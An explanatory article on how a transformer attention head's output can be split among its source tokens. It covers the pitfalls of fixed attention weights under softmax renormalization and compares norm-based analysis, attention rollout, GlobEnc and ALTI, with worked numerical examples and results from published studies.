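# Attributing an attention head's output to its source tokens: fixed-weight decompositions and softmax renormalization

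## What an attention head computes

Attribution means tracing a neural network's output back to the parts of the input that produced it. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, much of this work concerns attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. A head's output is a weighted sum with one term for each token it reads from, so it splits exactly into one piece per token. Several widely used methods rely on this split and treat the weights as fixed. But the weights come from a softmax function, which forces them to sum to one, so changing one token's weight changes the others too.

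### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in a learned table. This vector is the same in every sentence, so it can't capture meaning that depends on context. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The vector for "it" can record that this is a pronoun, but not whether the pronoun stands for the chicken or the road. The network has to bring information from the earlier words to the position of "it".

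The vectors pass through a stack of blocks (12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin). Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward layer, which works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it started from, so the vector at each position is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the sum at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

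An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, uses eight heads per layer, concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by one matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits that matrix into one block per head and shows that the layer's output is a sum with one term per head. What one head adds to the residual stream doesn't depend on the other heads in its layer, so it makes sense to study one head alone.

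### Scores, weights and values

An attention head computes an output at each destination position i by reading from source tokens j. In a model that predicts text from left to right, the source tokens are the token at i and all the tokens before it.

Write x_j for the residual-stream vector at source j. (Modern models rescale this vector just before the head uses it, a step called layer normalization; x_j then means the rescaled vector.) The head has four learned matrices. Its query matrix turns the vector at the destination into a query q, and its key matrix turns each source vector into a key k_j. The attention score of source j measures how well the two match:

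s_j = (q · k_j) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because they suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a region where the network barely learns. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

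Every weight is therefore positive, and the weights of one destination sum to one. To prevent a position from reading later tokens, Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight and add nothing to the denominator.

The two remaining matrices, value and output, decide what each source supplies. Multiply x_j by both and the result is the value vector v_j. The head output is then

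z = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

Many descriptions, including the original one, apply the output matrix after the sum. Applying it to each term before summing gives the same z, because matrix multiplication distributes over addition. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2020) moved the output matrix inside the sum, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) uses the same arrangement. Each v_j is then in the same coordinates as the residual stream, so one can compare it directly with what the head adds there.

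The vector x_j goes through the key matrix, where it affects the weights, and through the value matrix, where it affects what source j supplies. Replacing one token with another generally changes both.

### An example head

Real value vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show what matters here. Suppose a head has four source tokens: a start token S, which many models place at the beginning of every input, and three ordinary tokens B, C and D.

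| Source token | exp(s_j) | Attention weight a_j | Value vector v_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 12 | 0.60 | (0, 0) |
| B | 4 | 0.20 | (2, 0) |
| C | 3 | 0.15 | (2, 0) |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | (0, 4) |

The scores are about 2.48, 1.39, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials sum to 20, and dividing each exponential by 20 gives the weights. Adding the same constant to all four scores would not change the weights, which depend only on the differences between scores. The first coordinate of the head output is 0.20 × 2 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.7 and the second is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so z = (0.7, 0.2).

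S has most of the weight and a value vector of zero, a common pattern in attention heads. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. When there is none, these heads put their weight on the first token and do nothing. A token that gets a large weight but whose value vector adds little is called an attention sink. B and C have identical values, as two mentions of the same fact might. D has very little weight, but it is the only source whose value has a nonzero second coordinate.

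If the four weights are held at these numbers, z is a linear function of the value vectors. If B's value changes from (2, 0) to (3, 0), the output changes by 0.20 × (1, 0), to (0.9, 0.2). This change is the same whatever the values of C and D are. If two values change at once, their effects add.

Changing one token's score, unlike changing its value, changes the weights on the other tokens. If D's score rises until its exponential is 6 instead of 1, and all the values stay fixed, the denominator goes from 20 to 25 and D's weight from 0.05 to 0.24. The other three scores are unchanged, but the weight on S falls to 0.48, on B to 0.16 and on C to 0.12. The output is now (0.56, 0.96). Its first coordinate has dropped by 0.14, although D's value vector is zero in that coordinate. The whole drop comes from B and C, which lost weight to D.

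All this happens because the weights share one denominator. When D's exponential grows, the other weights all shrink by the same factor, here 20/25, so B and C keep their ratio of 4 to 3. Lowering D's score redistributes some of its weight to the others, raising them all by a common factor. No weight can change alone, since the total is always one.

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park et al., 2026) treats the same constraint as a design problem, since a head can't lower all its weights at once, even when none of the tokens in front of it is relevant. OpenAI's gpt-oss models loosen the constraint by adding a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on actual tokens sum to less than one, but these weights still share a denominator and move together. Gated attention, which Bae et al. also discuss, leaves the softmax unchanged and rescales the head's output afterwards. Sigmoid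 attention is a more drastic change that passes each score through its own squashing function with no common total. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) points out that this removes the link between one source's weight and another's.

### Where to look and what to copy

The practice of treating weights and values separately comes largely from Elhage and colleagues, who studied very small transformers with attention layers and no feedforward layers. They noticed that a head's four matrices act only in two pairs. The query and key matrices, which they called the QK circuit, together determine the weights. The value and output matrices, or OV circuit, together determine what a source token adds if the head reads from it. The usual summary is that QK determines where to look and OV determines what to copy. Oskin uses nearly the same words, and adds that researchers find the "where" fairly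 easy to read off a plot and the "what" opaque.

This separation limits what a head can do, because the destination token affects the weight on a source but not the source's value vector. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that reads from "keep" and makes "mind" more likely after "in" (keep … in mind) and "bay" more likely after "at" (keep … at bay). The head supplies the same value vector from "keep" in both cases, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found errors of this kind in their one-layer models.

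They justified studying the two circuits separately with a thought experiment called freezing attention patterns. An attention pattern is the full table of weights for a head, with one row per destination position. The model runs once on some input while every head's pattern is recorded, then runs again with each head using its recorded weights instead of computing new ones. On the same input, both runs give the same output. If a token is changed in the second run, the change can spread to other positions only through the value vectors, because the weights are fixed. In the small attention-only models, freezing the patterns makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) covers the same trick for ordinary transformers, where it makes the attention block linear.

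If the attention weights are held fixed, a head's output is linear in the source token vectors, so it can be split into a contribution from each one. Elhage and colleagues describe the attention pattern as a function of the source and destination tokens, but add in a footnote that it strictly depends on every token the head could read from, because the softmax normalizes over all of them.

(The word "freezing" has a second use. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, replace some heads' weights with averages that stay the same for all inputs, in order to make training cheaper. Freezing in the sense of Elhage and colleagues keeps the pattern that the model computed for one particular input.)

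Freezing attention patterns has since become routine. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call it a standard approach that divides understanding a transformer into two steps, first explaining the behavior given the attention patterns, then explaining why the patterns are what they are. Their own method, which graphs how a model's internal features influence one another on a given prompt, does only the first step. It freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalization, which makes the remaining interactions between features linear.

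One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the resulting graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that it contributes mainly by influencing the attention patterns, but the graph can't test this because it holds those patterns constant.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group at Anthropic, gives a plainer case. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a short passage that mentions an Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph with frozen patterns correctly showed a strong direct link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it didn't show why the heads had put their weight on "Sally". Kamath and colleagues then broke the attention scores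 down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the destination and one at the source. They note that even this doesn't fully explain a pattern, because scores at different positions compete in the softmax, and a large weight on one token may be due to a low score at another position.

### Two questions about one vector

The example head computed its output, (0.7, 0.2), with the weights 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. A researcher may want to know how much of this vector came from token j, given those weights. The task is then to divide up a finished sum.

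Or the researcher may want to know what the vector would be without token j. People ask the same kind of question when they test a whole model by deletion. As Ferrando and colleagues describe, they usually remove one token from the input, run the model again, and take the change in the predicted word's probability as an estimate of that token's importance. For a single head, the researcher compares z with the output the head would have produced without token j, using the weights it would then have had.

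Both questions are legitimate, and they can have different answers.

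## Splitting one layer's output with the attention weights fixed

The head output is a sum with one term per source token, so the split gives source j its weighted value, a_j v_j. To compute these terms at one destination position, a researcher runs the model, records the attention weights and value vectors, and multiplies each v_j by its a_j. The length of each resulting vector can be used to measure how much that token contributed. Kobayashi and colleagues call this norm-based analysis, where the norm is the Euclidean length.

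In the example head the procedure gives these pieces:

| Source token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weighted value | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.60 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 |
| C | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |
| D | 0.05 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 |

The four weighted values sum to z = (0.7, 0.2). S has the largest weight, but its weighted value has the smallest norm. D has a third of C's weight, but its weighted value has two thirds the norm of C's because D's value vector is twice as long.

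With the weights fixed, the output is linear in the value vectors, so the pieces sum exactly to the output. This would be true for any weights, even ones that don't sum to one, so it is no evidence that the split captures how the weights affect each other. S's piece is zero, but S has 0.60 of the total attention weight, which the other three tokens would otherwise share.

Each head in a layer gives source token j its own weighted value. Adding these up over the heads gives one vector per source token for the whole layer. These vectors sum to the layer's output, apart from a bias (a learned vector that some models add at every position). Kobayashi and colleagues leave the bias out because it doesn't depend on the tokens.

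They take the norm after adding up the heads, which can give a different result from averaging the heads' norms. Suppose a second head also reads from B and its weighted value is (−0.3, 0). The layer then adds (0.4, 0) + (−0.3, 0) = (0.1, 0) from B, with norm 0.1, although the two heads' norms average 0.35. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) averages the norms of the separate heads. That average measures how much the heads read from a token, but it can overstate what the layer adds because of that token.

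### Large weights on small vectors

In 2020, when many studies of attention looked only at the weights, Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed BERT to find out how much this left out. BERT is an early language model that reads a whole passage in both directions, and their version had 12 layers of 12 heads. They ran it on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. Each passage consisted of two consecutive paragraphs, with a special token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph.

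If all the value vectors in a head had the same length, weights and norms would rank the tokens identically. In BERT, the lengths had a standard deviation of 22% of their mean, averaged over heads. In the most uneven head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of this variation seems to come from the value and output matrices, since the vectors that enter the heads varied by only about 12%.

Special tokens were the most striking case. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT's heads put very large weights on separators, but that changing these weights had little effect on the model's predictions. They guessed that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing useful to collect. Kobayashi and colleagues also found large weights on separators, the start token, periods and commas, but the weighted values of these tokens were generally small. For separators, the rank correlation between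 a token's weight and the length of its value vector was −0.69, so heads tended to put more weight on shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for periods and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

This fits Clark and colleagues' guess, but it doesn't show what the heads would do without separators, because a separator with a large weight and a short value vector is in the same situation as S.

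Common words showed a similar pattern. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in BERT's training data and compared the ranks with each token's average weight and average value length. Rarer words had longer value vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but the weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). Without the special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. So BERT reduces the contribution of frequent words mainly through shorter value vectors, which a plot of the weights alone doesn't show.

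### A test on word alignment

These results show that norms and weights differ, but not which is the better guide. To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues used translation, where human annotators can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. They trained a German-to-English transformer whose decoder, the part that writes the English text, has six layers of four heads. Some of the decoder's heads read from the German sentence. For each English word, the researchers picked the German token with the largest weight, or the one with the largest norm, and compared the choices with human alignments. They scored both methods by alignment error rate, which is lower when the match is closer, and averaged over five training runs.

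A decoder reads in the English word it has just written and produces the next one, so either word could be the one that a head aligns. Kobayashi and colleagues tried both:

| English word to align | Layers | Error, weights | Error, norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word just read in | Average of all | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| The word just read in | Best | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| The next word | Average of all | 68.4 | 62.9 |
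| The next word | Best | 47.7 | 41.4 |

Norms did better than attention weights throughout. Of two dedicated alignment programs, their best score of 25.0 (lower is better) beat fast_align (28.4) but not GIZA++ (21.0). Much of the gain comes from the token that marks the end of the German sentence, which tends to get large weights and short value vectors, as separators do in BERT. When the researchers trained a model with eight heads per layer, the gap in the best layer was wider, with 26.3 for norms and 38.7 for weights.

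The best-layer scores are slightly optimistic because finding the best layer requires the human alignments. Choosing the layer with the largest average norm avoids this, and for the word just read in it gave the same error, 25.0. For the next word it gave 83.0. Large norms therefore don't identify a layer that aligns words well unless one already knows which word to look at, and Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason for future work. Human alignments also record only which words translate each other, and a model may use other words too when it writes. A method that matches the annotators better finds sensible links, but it might still be wrong about what the model relied on.

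Mohebbi and colleagues had a clearer idea of which word the model needs. In French, *livre* (book) and *livres* (books) sound the same, so a speech recognition model has to get the plural from a word such as *les*. On 1,000 recordings that all five of their models transcribed correctly, they measured how much each layer's representation of the ambiguous word drew on this cue. Raw weights were nearly uniform and gave little information. The results from norms largely matched those from value zeroing, and both methods identified layers where the trained models used the cue. Value zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes. This agreement supports using norms over weights, but value zeroing also leaves the layer's attention weights unchanged, so it can't reveal errors caused by treating them as fixed.

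### Adding the residual connection and layer normalization

BERT adds the attention output to the vector x_i already at the destination (the residual connection) and then applies layer normalization to the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended the split to this whole block in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). The residual connection is easy to include because it adds one more piece, which belongs to the destination token.

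Layer normalization takes more care. For an input vector y, it subtracts the mean of y's coordinates, m(y), divides by their standard deviation, s(y), multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor γ, and adds a learned vector β:

LN(y) = γ (y − m(y)) / s(y) + β

If y is a sum of pieces y_j, the mean of the sum is the sum of the means, so the subtraction splits without trouble. Multiplying by γ does too. The standard deviation doesn't, since it depends on all the pieces together. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore compute s(y) once, for the full vector, and divide every piece by that same number:

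LN(y) = Σ_j γ (y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y) + β

The pieces again add up exactly to the true output, apart from β, as long as s(y) stays at the value the model computed. But s(y) is a second denominator that the tokens share, so each token's normalized piece depends on the other tokens. Suppose a simplified normalization divides a vector by its length, and the two pieces are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their sum has length 5, so they become (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). Without the second piece, the length would be 3 and the first piece would become (1, 0).

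Kobayashi and colleagues used the extended split to measure how much of a position's new vector comes from other tokens. They summed the pieces from all other tokens and took the norm, then did the same for the destination token's own pieces, including the residual connection. Their context-mixing ratio is the first norm divided by the sum of the two norms. The table gives its average on the Wikipedia passages, in percent, for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a similar model with a different training recipe.

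| What the measure covers | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Norms, attention only | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with the residual connection counted as half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Norms, attention and residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Norms, with layer normalization as well | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Using norms instead of weights lowers the estimate of mixing a little. Including the residual connection lowers it a lot, because x_i is much longer than what attention adds to it. The third row uses Abnar and Zuidema's earlier assumption that x_i and the attention output have equal influence, and its estimate is more than twice the one from the measured norms.

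The low ratio is stable across training runs, averaging 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 over 25 copies of BERT-base trained with different random seeds. It varied more with model size, from 14.9% in BERT-large to 37.3% in the two-layer BERT-tiny. Individual tokens in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. In the middle and later layers, the ratio was higher for masked tokens (19 to 30%) than for tokens in general (15 to 20%), as one would expect if the model has to guess a hidden word from its context.

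I would trust the measurement here more than the explanation for it. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the value and output matrices shrink their inputs, so the heads put much of their weight on short vectors, where it has little effect. Their estimate that BERT-base's matrices scale a random input by 0.88 on average fits this explanation. But they estimate 1.30 for RoBERTa-base, so its matrices lengthen vectors, yet its mixing ratio is lower than BERT-base's. They also suggest that the low ratios help explain why other researchers could overwrite many heads' attention patterns with little loss, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

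### Length or direction

A norm measures a piece's length but not its direction, so the norms add up to the norm of the output only if all the pieces point the same way. In the example head, the norms sum to 0.9, but the output z has length 0.73 because D's piece is at a right angle to the others.

The gap widens when pieces cancel. Change C's value vector from (2, 0) to (−2, 0) and leave everything else alone. C's weighted value becomes (−0.3, 0), which has the same norm as before, so the four norms are still 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The output, however, is now (0.1, 0.2), with length 0.22. Someone who saw only the norms would have no idea that C now undoes most of what B does. Turning the norms into percentages makes matters worse, because they then look like shares of an output when they aren't. (ALTI, a later method, measures the distance between each piece and the total instead.)

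The alternative is to choose a direction u in advance and take the dot product of each piece with it. These projections can be positive or negative, and they sum to the projection of the full output, u · z = Σ_j a_j (u · v_j). With u = (1, 0), the projections for the altered head are 0.4 for B, −0.3 for C and 0 for D, which sum to 0.1, the first coordinate of z. With u = (0, 1), the projection is 0.2 for D and 0 for the rest. The ranking depends on u, so its usefulness depends on how well the choice of u is justified.

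A language model computes the logit of a candidate next token as the dot product of the final vector with a learned vector for that token, called its unembedding vector. Projecting a head's output onto the unembedding vector gives the head's direct contribution to the logit, a technique called direct logit attribution. Projecting each weighted value splits that contribution by source token. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, gives pseudocode that sums these projections over all heads and layers to compare two groups of source tokens. *DePass* (2025) likewise splits the final vector into components whose projections sum to the logit.

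Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, split head outputs by source token in Pythia-2.8b, a mid-sized open model. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and projected the weighted values onto the correct answer. In some heads the subject (the Colosseum) contributed more than ten times as much as the relation (is in the country of), and in others the reverse was true. In a third group, which drew on both, the subject's contribution favored the correct answer and the relation's contribution favored countries in general. The head's total contribution doesn't separate these two effects. Chughtai and colleagues warn that the method suits short prompts better than long ones, where the model may have stored a word's information at another position before the head reads it.

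Projections can also find heads that attention weights miss. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that answer a question from a fact hidden in a long text, when the answer doesn't appear there word for word. They scored each head by the projections of its weighted values onto the answer, comparing the hidden fact with the rest of the text. As a control, they computed the same score from the attention weights alone. They then disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads under each method, by replacing their query vectors with an average, and measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. Qwen3-8B's answer score fell from 0.401 to 0.000 with the heads chosen by projection disabled, and to 0.148 with those chosen by weights disabled. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 0.077 and 0.346.

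Projection and attention weights did about equally well on two of the six models. Weights did better on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling the top 20 heads left 0.118 when the heads were chosen by weights and 0.369 when they were chosen by projection. Gema and colleagues conclude that projection mainly makes the selection more reliable. Their experiment tests the choice of heads, not whether the split among source tokens within a head is right.

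Projecting a piece onto a logit measures only what the piece adds directly to the final vector, not its effects through later layers. The projection also has to account for the layer normalization just before the logits, usually by holding the scale fixed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores layer normalization when writing out the decomposition.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error that comes from holding the layer normalization scale fixed. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared direct logit attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and normalized again. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the true change, with a confidence interval of 30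 to 66%. In a version they fine-tuned to work without layer normalization, the difference was zero. They tested whole heads, so the error for a single source token may be larger or smaller. But the result shows that a term in an exact sum can still be a poor estimate of the effect of removing it.

### Where zero lies

Both measures also depend on something that is easy to overlook, the position of zero among the value vectors. Suppose we add the same vector b to every value vector. The head output becomes

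Σ_j a_j (v_j + b) = z + b

because the weights sum to one. Token j's piece becomes a_j v_j + a_j b. The output has moved by a constant that doesn't depend on the tokens or the weights, but the split hands this constant out to the tokens in proportion to their weights.

With b = (1, 0), the example head changes like this:

| Source token | Piece before | Norm before | Piece after | Norm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
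| S | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| B | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| C | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | (0.45, 0) | 0.45 |
| D | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0.05, 0.2) | 0.21 |

S goes from last place to a tie for first, and its projection onto (1, 0) goes from 0 to 0.6. If the layer's output bias then subtracts b, the layer gives its original output for every input. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have different splits.

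This matters in practice because some models also have a bias in the value computation. After the output matrix, it adds the same vector to every v_j, just as b does. Kobayashi and colleagues keep this value bias in the value vectors but drop the output bias, arguing that a fixed vector is irrelevant to how tokens interact. But for a single head, the value bias also adds only a fixed vector to the output. Moving it into the output bias would change the norms without changing anything the model computes.

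There is still a good argument for measuring from zero, because a head that outputs zero leaves the residual stream unchanged, and a token with a zero value vector therefore adds nothing when the head attends to it. This makes it reasonable to say that BERT's heads do nothing when they attend to separators. The argument is weaker when the value vectors in a head share a large component. The head then adds roughly that component whichever ordinary token it attends to, and the later layers were trained with it present. Attending to a token with a zero value vector removes some of that component, so it changes the input to those layers.

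A researcher could instead subtract the average value vector, computed over many tokens and texts, before splitting the output. The pieces would then describe how each token differs from a typical one, and they would sum to the output minus that average. The model doesn't determine which reference point is right, so an analysis should state the one it uses. Masking a token avoids the choice, because changing the reference point by b shifts the outputs with and without the token by b and leaves their difference the same.

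## Carrying the split through many layers

The split for one layer divides an output among the layer's input vectors. In the first layer, these vectors represent the input tokens. From the second layer on, each position already holds a mixture, so a large weight on the position of "road" may bring in information that came from "chicken". To attribute a prediction to input tokens, a method has to chain the layers together. The methods in this section do this with the attention weights from a single run of the model.

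### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which needs nothing but the attention weights. It has four steps:

1. Average the weights of all heads in a layer. This gives one matrix per layer, with a row for each destination position and a column for each source.
2. Add the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This stands for the residual connection.
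3. Divide every row by two, so that it sums to one again.
4. Multiply the matrices of all the layers, with the last layer on the left.

Row i of the product gives each input token's credit for the final vector at position i. This credit is the sum over all paths from the token to that position, with the shares along each path multiplied together.

In a left-to-right model with two tokens and two layers, the first token can read only itself, so its row is (1, 0) in both layers. Suppose the second token's averaged weights are (0.8, 0.2) in the first layer and (0.6, 0.4) in the second.

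| Layer | Weights of the second token | After mixing with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |

After layer 1, the first position holds only the first token, and the second position holds 0.4 from the first token and 0.6 from the second. In layer 2, the second position takes 0.3 from the first position and 0.7 from itself. The first token's credit is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the second token's is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

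The half-and-half mixture in step 3 is a poor assumption. Abnar and Zuidema write the layer's output as V + WV, where V holds the vectors at all positions and W the attention weights, and then rescale. This leaves out the value and output matrices, so attention appears to contribute as much as the residual connection. Kobayashi and colleagues measured a share of only about 19% for the other tokens in BERT-base. If attention gets a share of 0.2 instead of 0.5 in the two-token example, the mixed rows become (0.16, 0.84) and (0.12, 0.88), and the first token's credit falls from 0.58 to 0.26. The second token now gets more credit than the first, even though the attention weights haven't changed.

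Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, tested the assumption on versions of BERT trained for three classification tasks. They ran rollout with the fixed half, then with a share measured from the vectors at each position, and compared both with importance scores computed from gradients. Using the measured share raised the rank correlation from −0.24 to 0.19 on SST-2 (the sentiment of short movie-review sentences), from −0.05 to 0.27 on MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and from 0.13 to 0.53 on HateXplain (hate speech). Gradients are only one way of attributing a prediction, so the higher correlations show better agreement between two methods. The negative correlations still count against the fixed half.

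In left-to-right models, rollout also concentrates credit on early tokens, because credit can only move toward earlier positions. If the row (0.3, 0.7) repeated over twelve layers, the second token would keep 0.7¹² of the credit for its own position, or about 1.4%. The first token would get the rest, although its weight in each layer is only 0.3. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models that attend in both directions, and they warn that in other models one should first correct for how many tokens each position can attend to. In a *DePass* example with the prompt "The capital of France is", rollout gives 0.35 to the start token and 0.13 to every other token. The scores are the same whether the word to be explained is "Paris" or "known", because the calculation doesn't use the output.

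Abnar and Zuidema's own results were better than these problems suggest. They trained a small six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, then replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, rollout at the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights. But the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69, nearly as high without any chaining. On a sentiment model, where they compared against gradients, rollout reached 0.13 and raw weights 0.09.

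They also proposed attention flow, which treats the same mixed weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that can pass from a final position to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge. In the two-token example, the first token can receive 0.3 directly and 0.4 through the second position, so its flow is 0.7. The second token's flow is 0.6. These flows don't sum to one, so they aren't shares of a whole. Flow did about as well as rollout on the verb task at the last layer (0.70) and better in the middle layers. But its computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's grows with the square, so flow takes 10,000 times as much computation on a text ten times as long. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) leaves flow out of its experiments for this reason.

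### Measuring each layer's shares

Rollout's fourth step works with any matrix of shares, so a natural improvement is to replace the attention weights, and GlobEnc replaces them with norms. Modarressi and colleagues started from the norm-based analysis of the attention block and added the layer normalization that BERT applies after the feedforward layer, again holding the scale at its observed value. They left out the feedforward layer's output because it isn't linear, although it still affects that scale. They then multiplied the matrices of norms across layers.

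On SST-2, GlobEnc's correlation with the gradient scores was 0.77, and norms with only the residual connection reached 0.73. Adding the first layer normalization without the second dropped the correlation to −0.21, below that of raw weights. Modarressi and colleagues found that each normalization has a few coordinates with extreme learned factors, which tend to have opposite signs in the two normalizations. They suspect that the two normalizations partly cancel each other. A method that includes more of the model is therefore not always more accurate, at least when it measures pieces by their norms.

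Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept rollout's multiplication and changed the measure. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), splits the output of the whole attention block, including the residual connection and layer normalization, into one piece per source token. Call the block's output at position i y, and the piece from source j t_j. ALTI measures the Manhattan distance between them, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates:

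d_j = ‖y − t_j‖₁

A piece close to the output counts as a large contribution. ALTI subtracts the distance from the Manhattan length of y, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the total:

c_j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − d_j) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y‖₁ − d_k)

These scores fill one row of the layer's matrix. Since the piece from the destination token already contains the residual connection, ALTI needs no half-and-half assumption and multiplies the matrices directly.

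Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, the pieces point in much more varied directions than the full vectors do, so their lengths alone are little help in determining how they combine. Second, a few coordinates in these models take very large values, which dominate the Euclidean norm because it squares them.

I apply the distance to the example head, leaving out the residual connection and the normalization. With the original values, the output is (0.7, 0.2), with Manhattan length 0.9. The distances are 0.9 for S, 0.5 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.7 for D, so the shares are 0, 44%, 33% and 22%, the same as from the norms. When C's value is (−2, 0), the output is (0.1, 0.2), with length 0.3. The distances for B and C are now 0.5 and 0.6, both greater than that length, so both tokens get zero and D gets 100%. ALTI's scores correctly reflect that B and C together contribute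 little to the final sum. But B and C get the same score as S, whose value vector is zero, so the scores don't show that two large pieces cancelled.

Like norms, distances depend on where zero lies. Adding (1, 0) to every value vector raises S from 0 to 32%.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on three sentiment datasets and on predicting whether a verb is singular or plural. They ranked the input tokens, removed the top 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and averaged the drop in the probability of the model's original answer. This average is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the model gets only the top tokens, so lower is better. The table shows both for BERT, with comprehensiveness first. Integrated gradients, the best gradient method on average, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

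| Dataset | Rollout | GlobEnc | Integrated gradients | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.317 / 0.044 |
| Yelp | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.255 / 0.022 |
| IMDB | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.308 / 0.031 |
| Verb number | 0.108 / 0.292 | 0.251 / 0.178 | 0.315 / 0.171 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI did best in every comparison except one on Yelp, where it tied with another variant of integrated gradients. It also led on SST-2 for RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The Yelp comprehensiveness of 0.255 is given as 0.221 in the same paper's comparison of distance measures, but this doesn't change the ranking. Most of the gain comes from using a distance instead of norms. On SST-2 with BERT, norms chained by rollout scored 0.134, Euclidean distance 0.300 and Manhattan distance 0.317. Adding the second layer normalization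 made a large difference to GlobEnc but had a negligible effect on ALTI.

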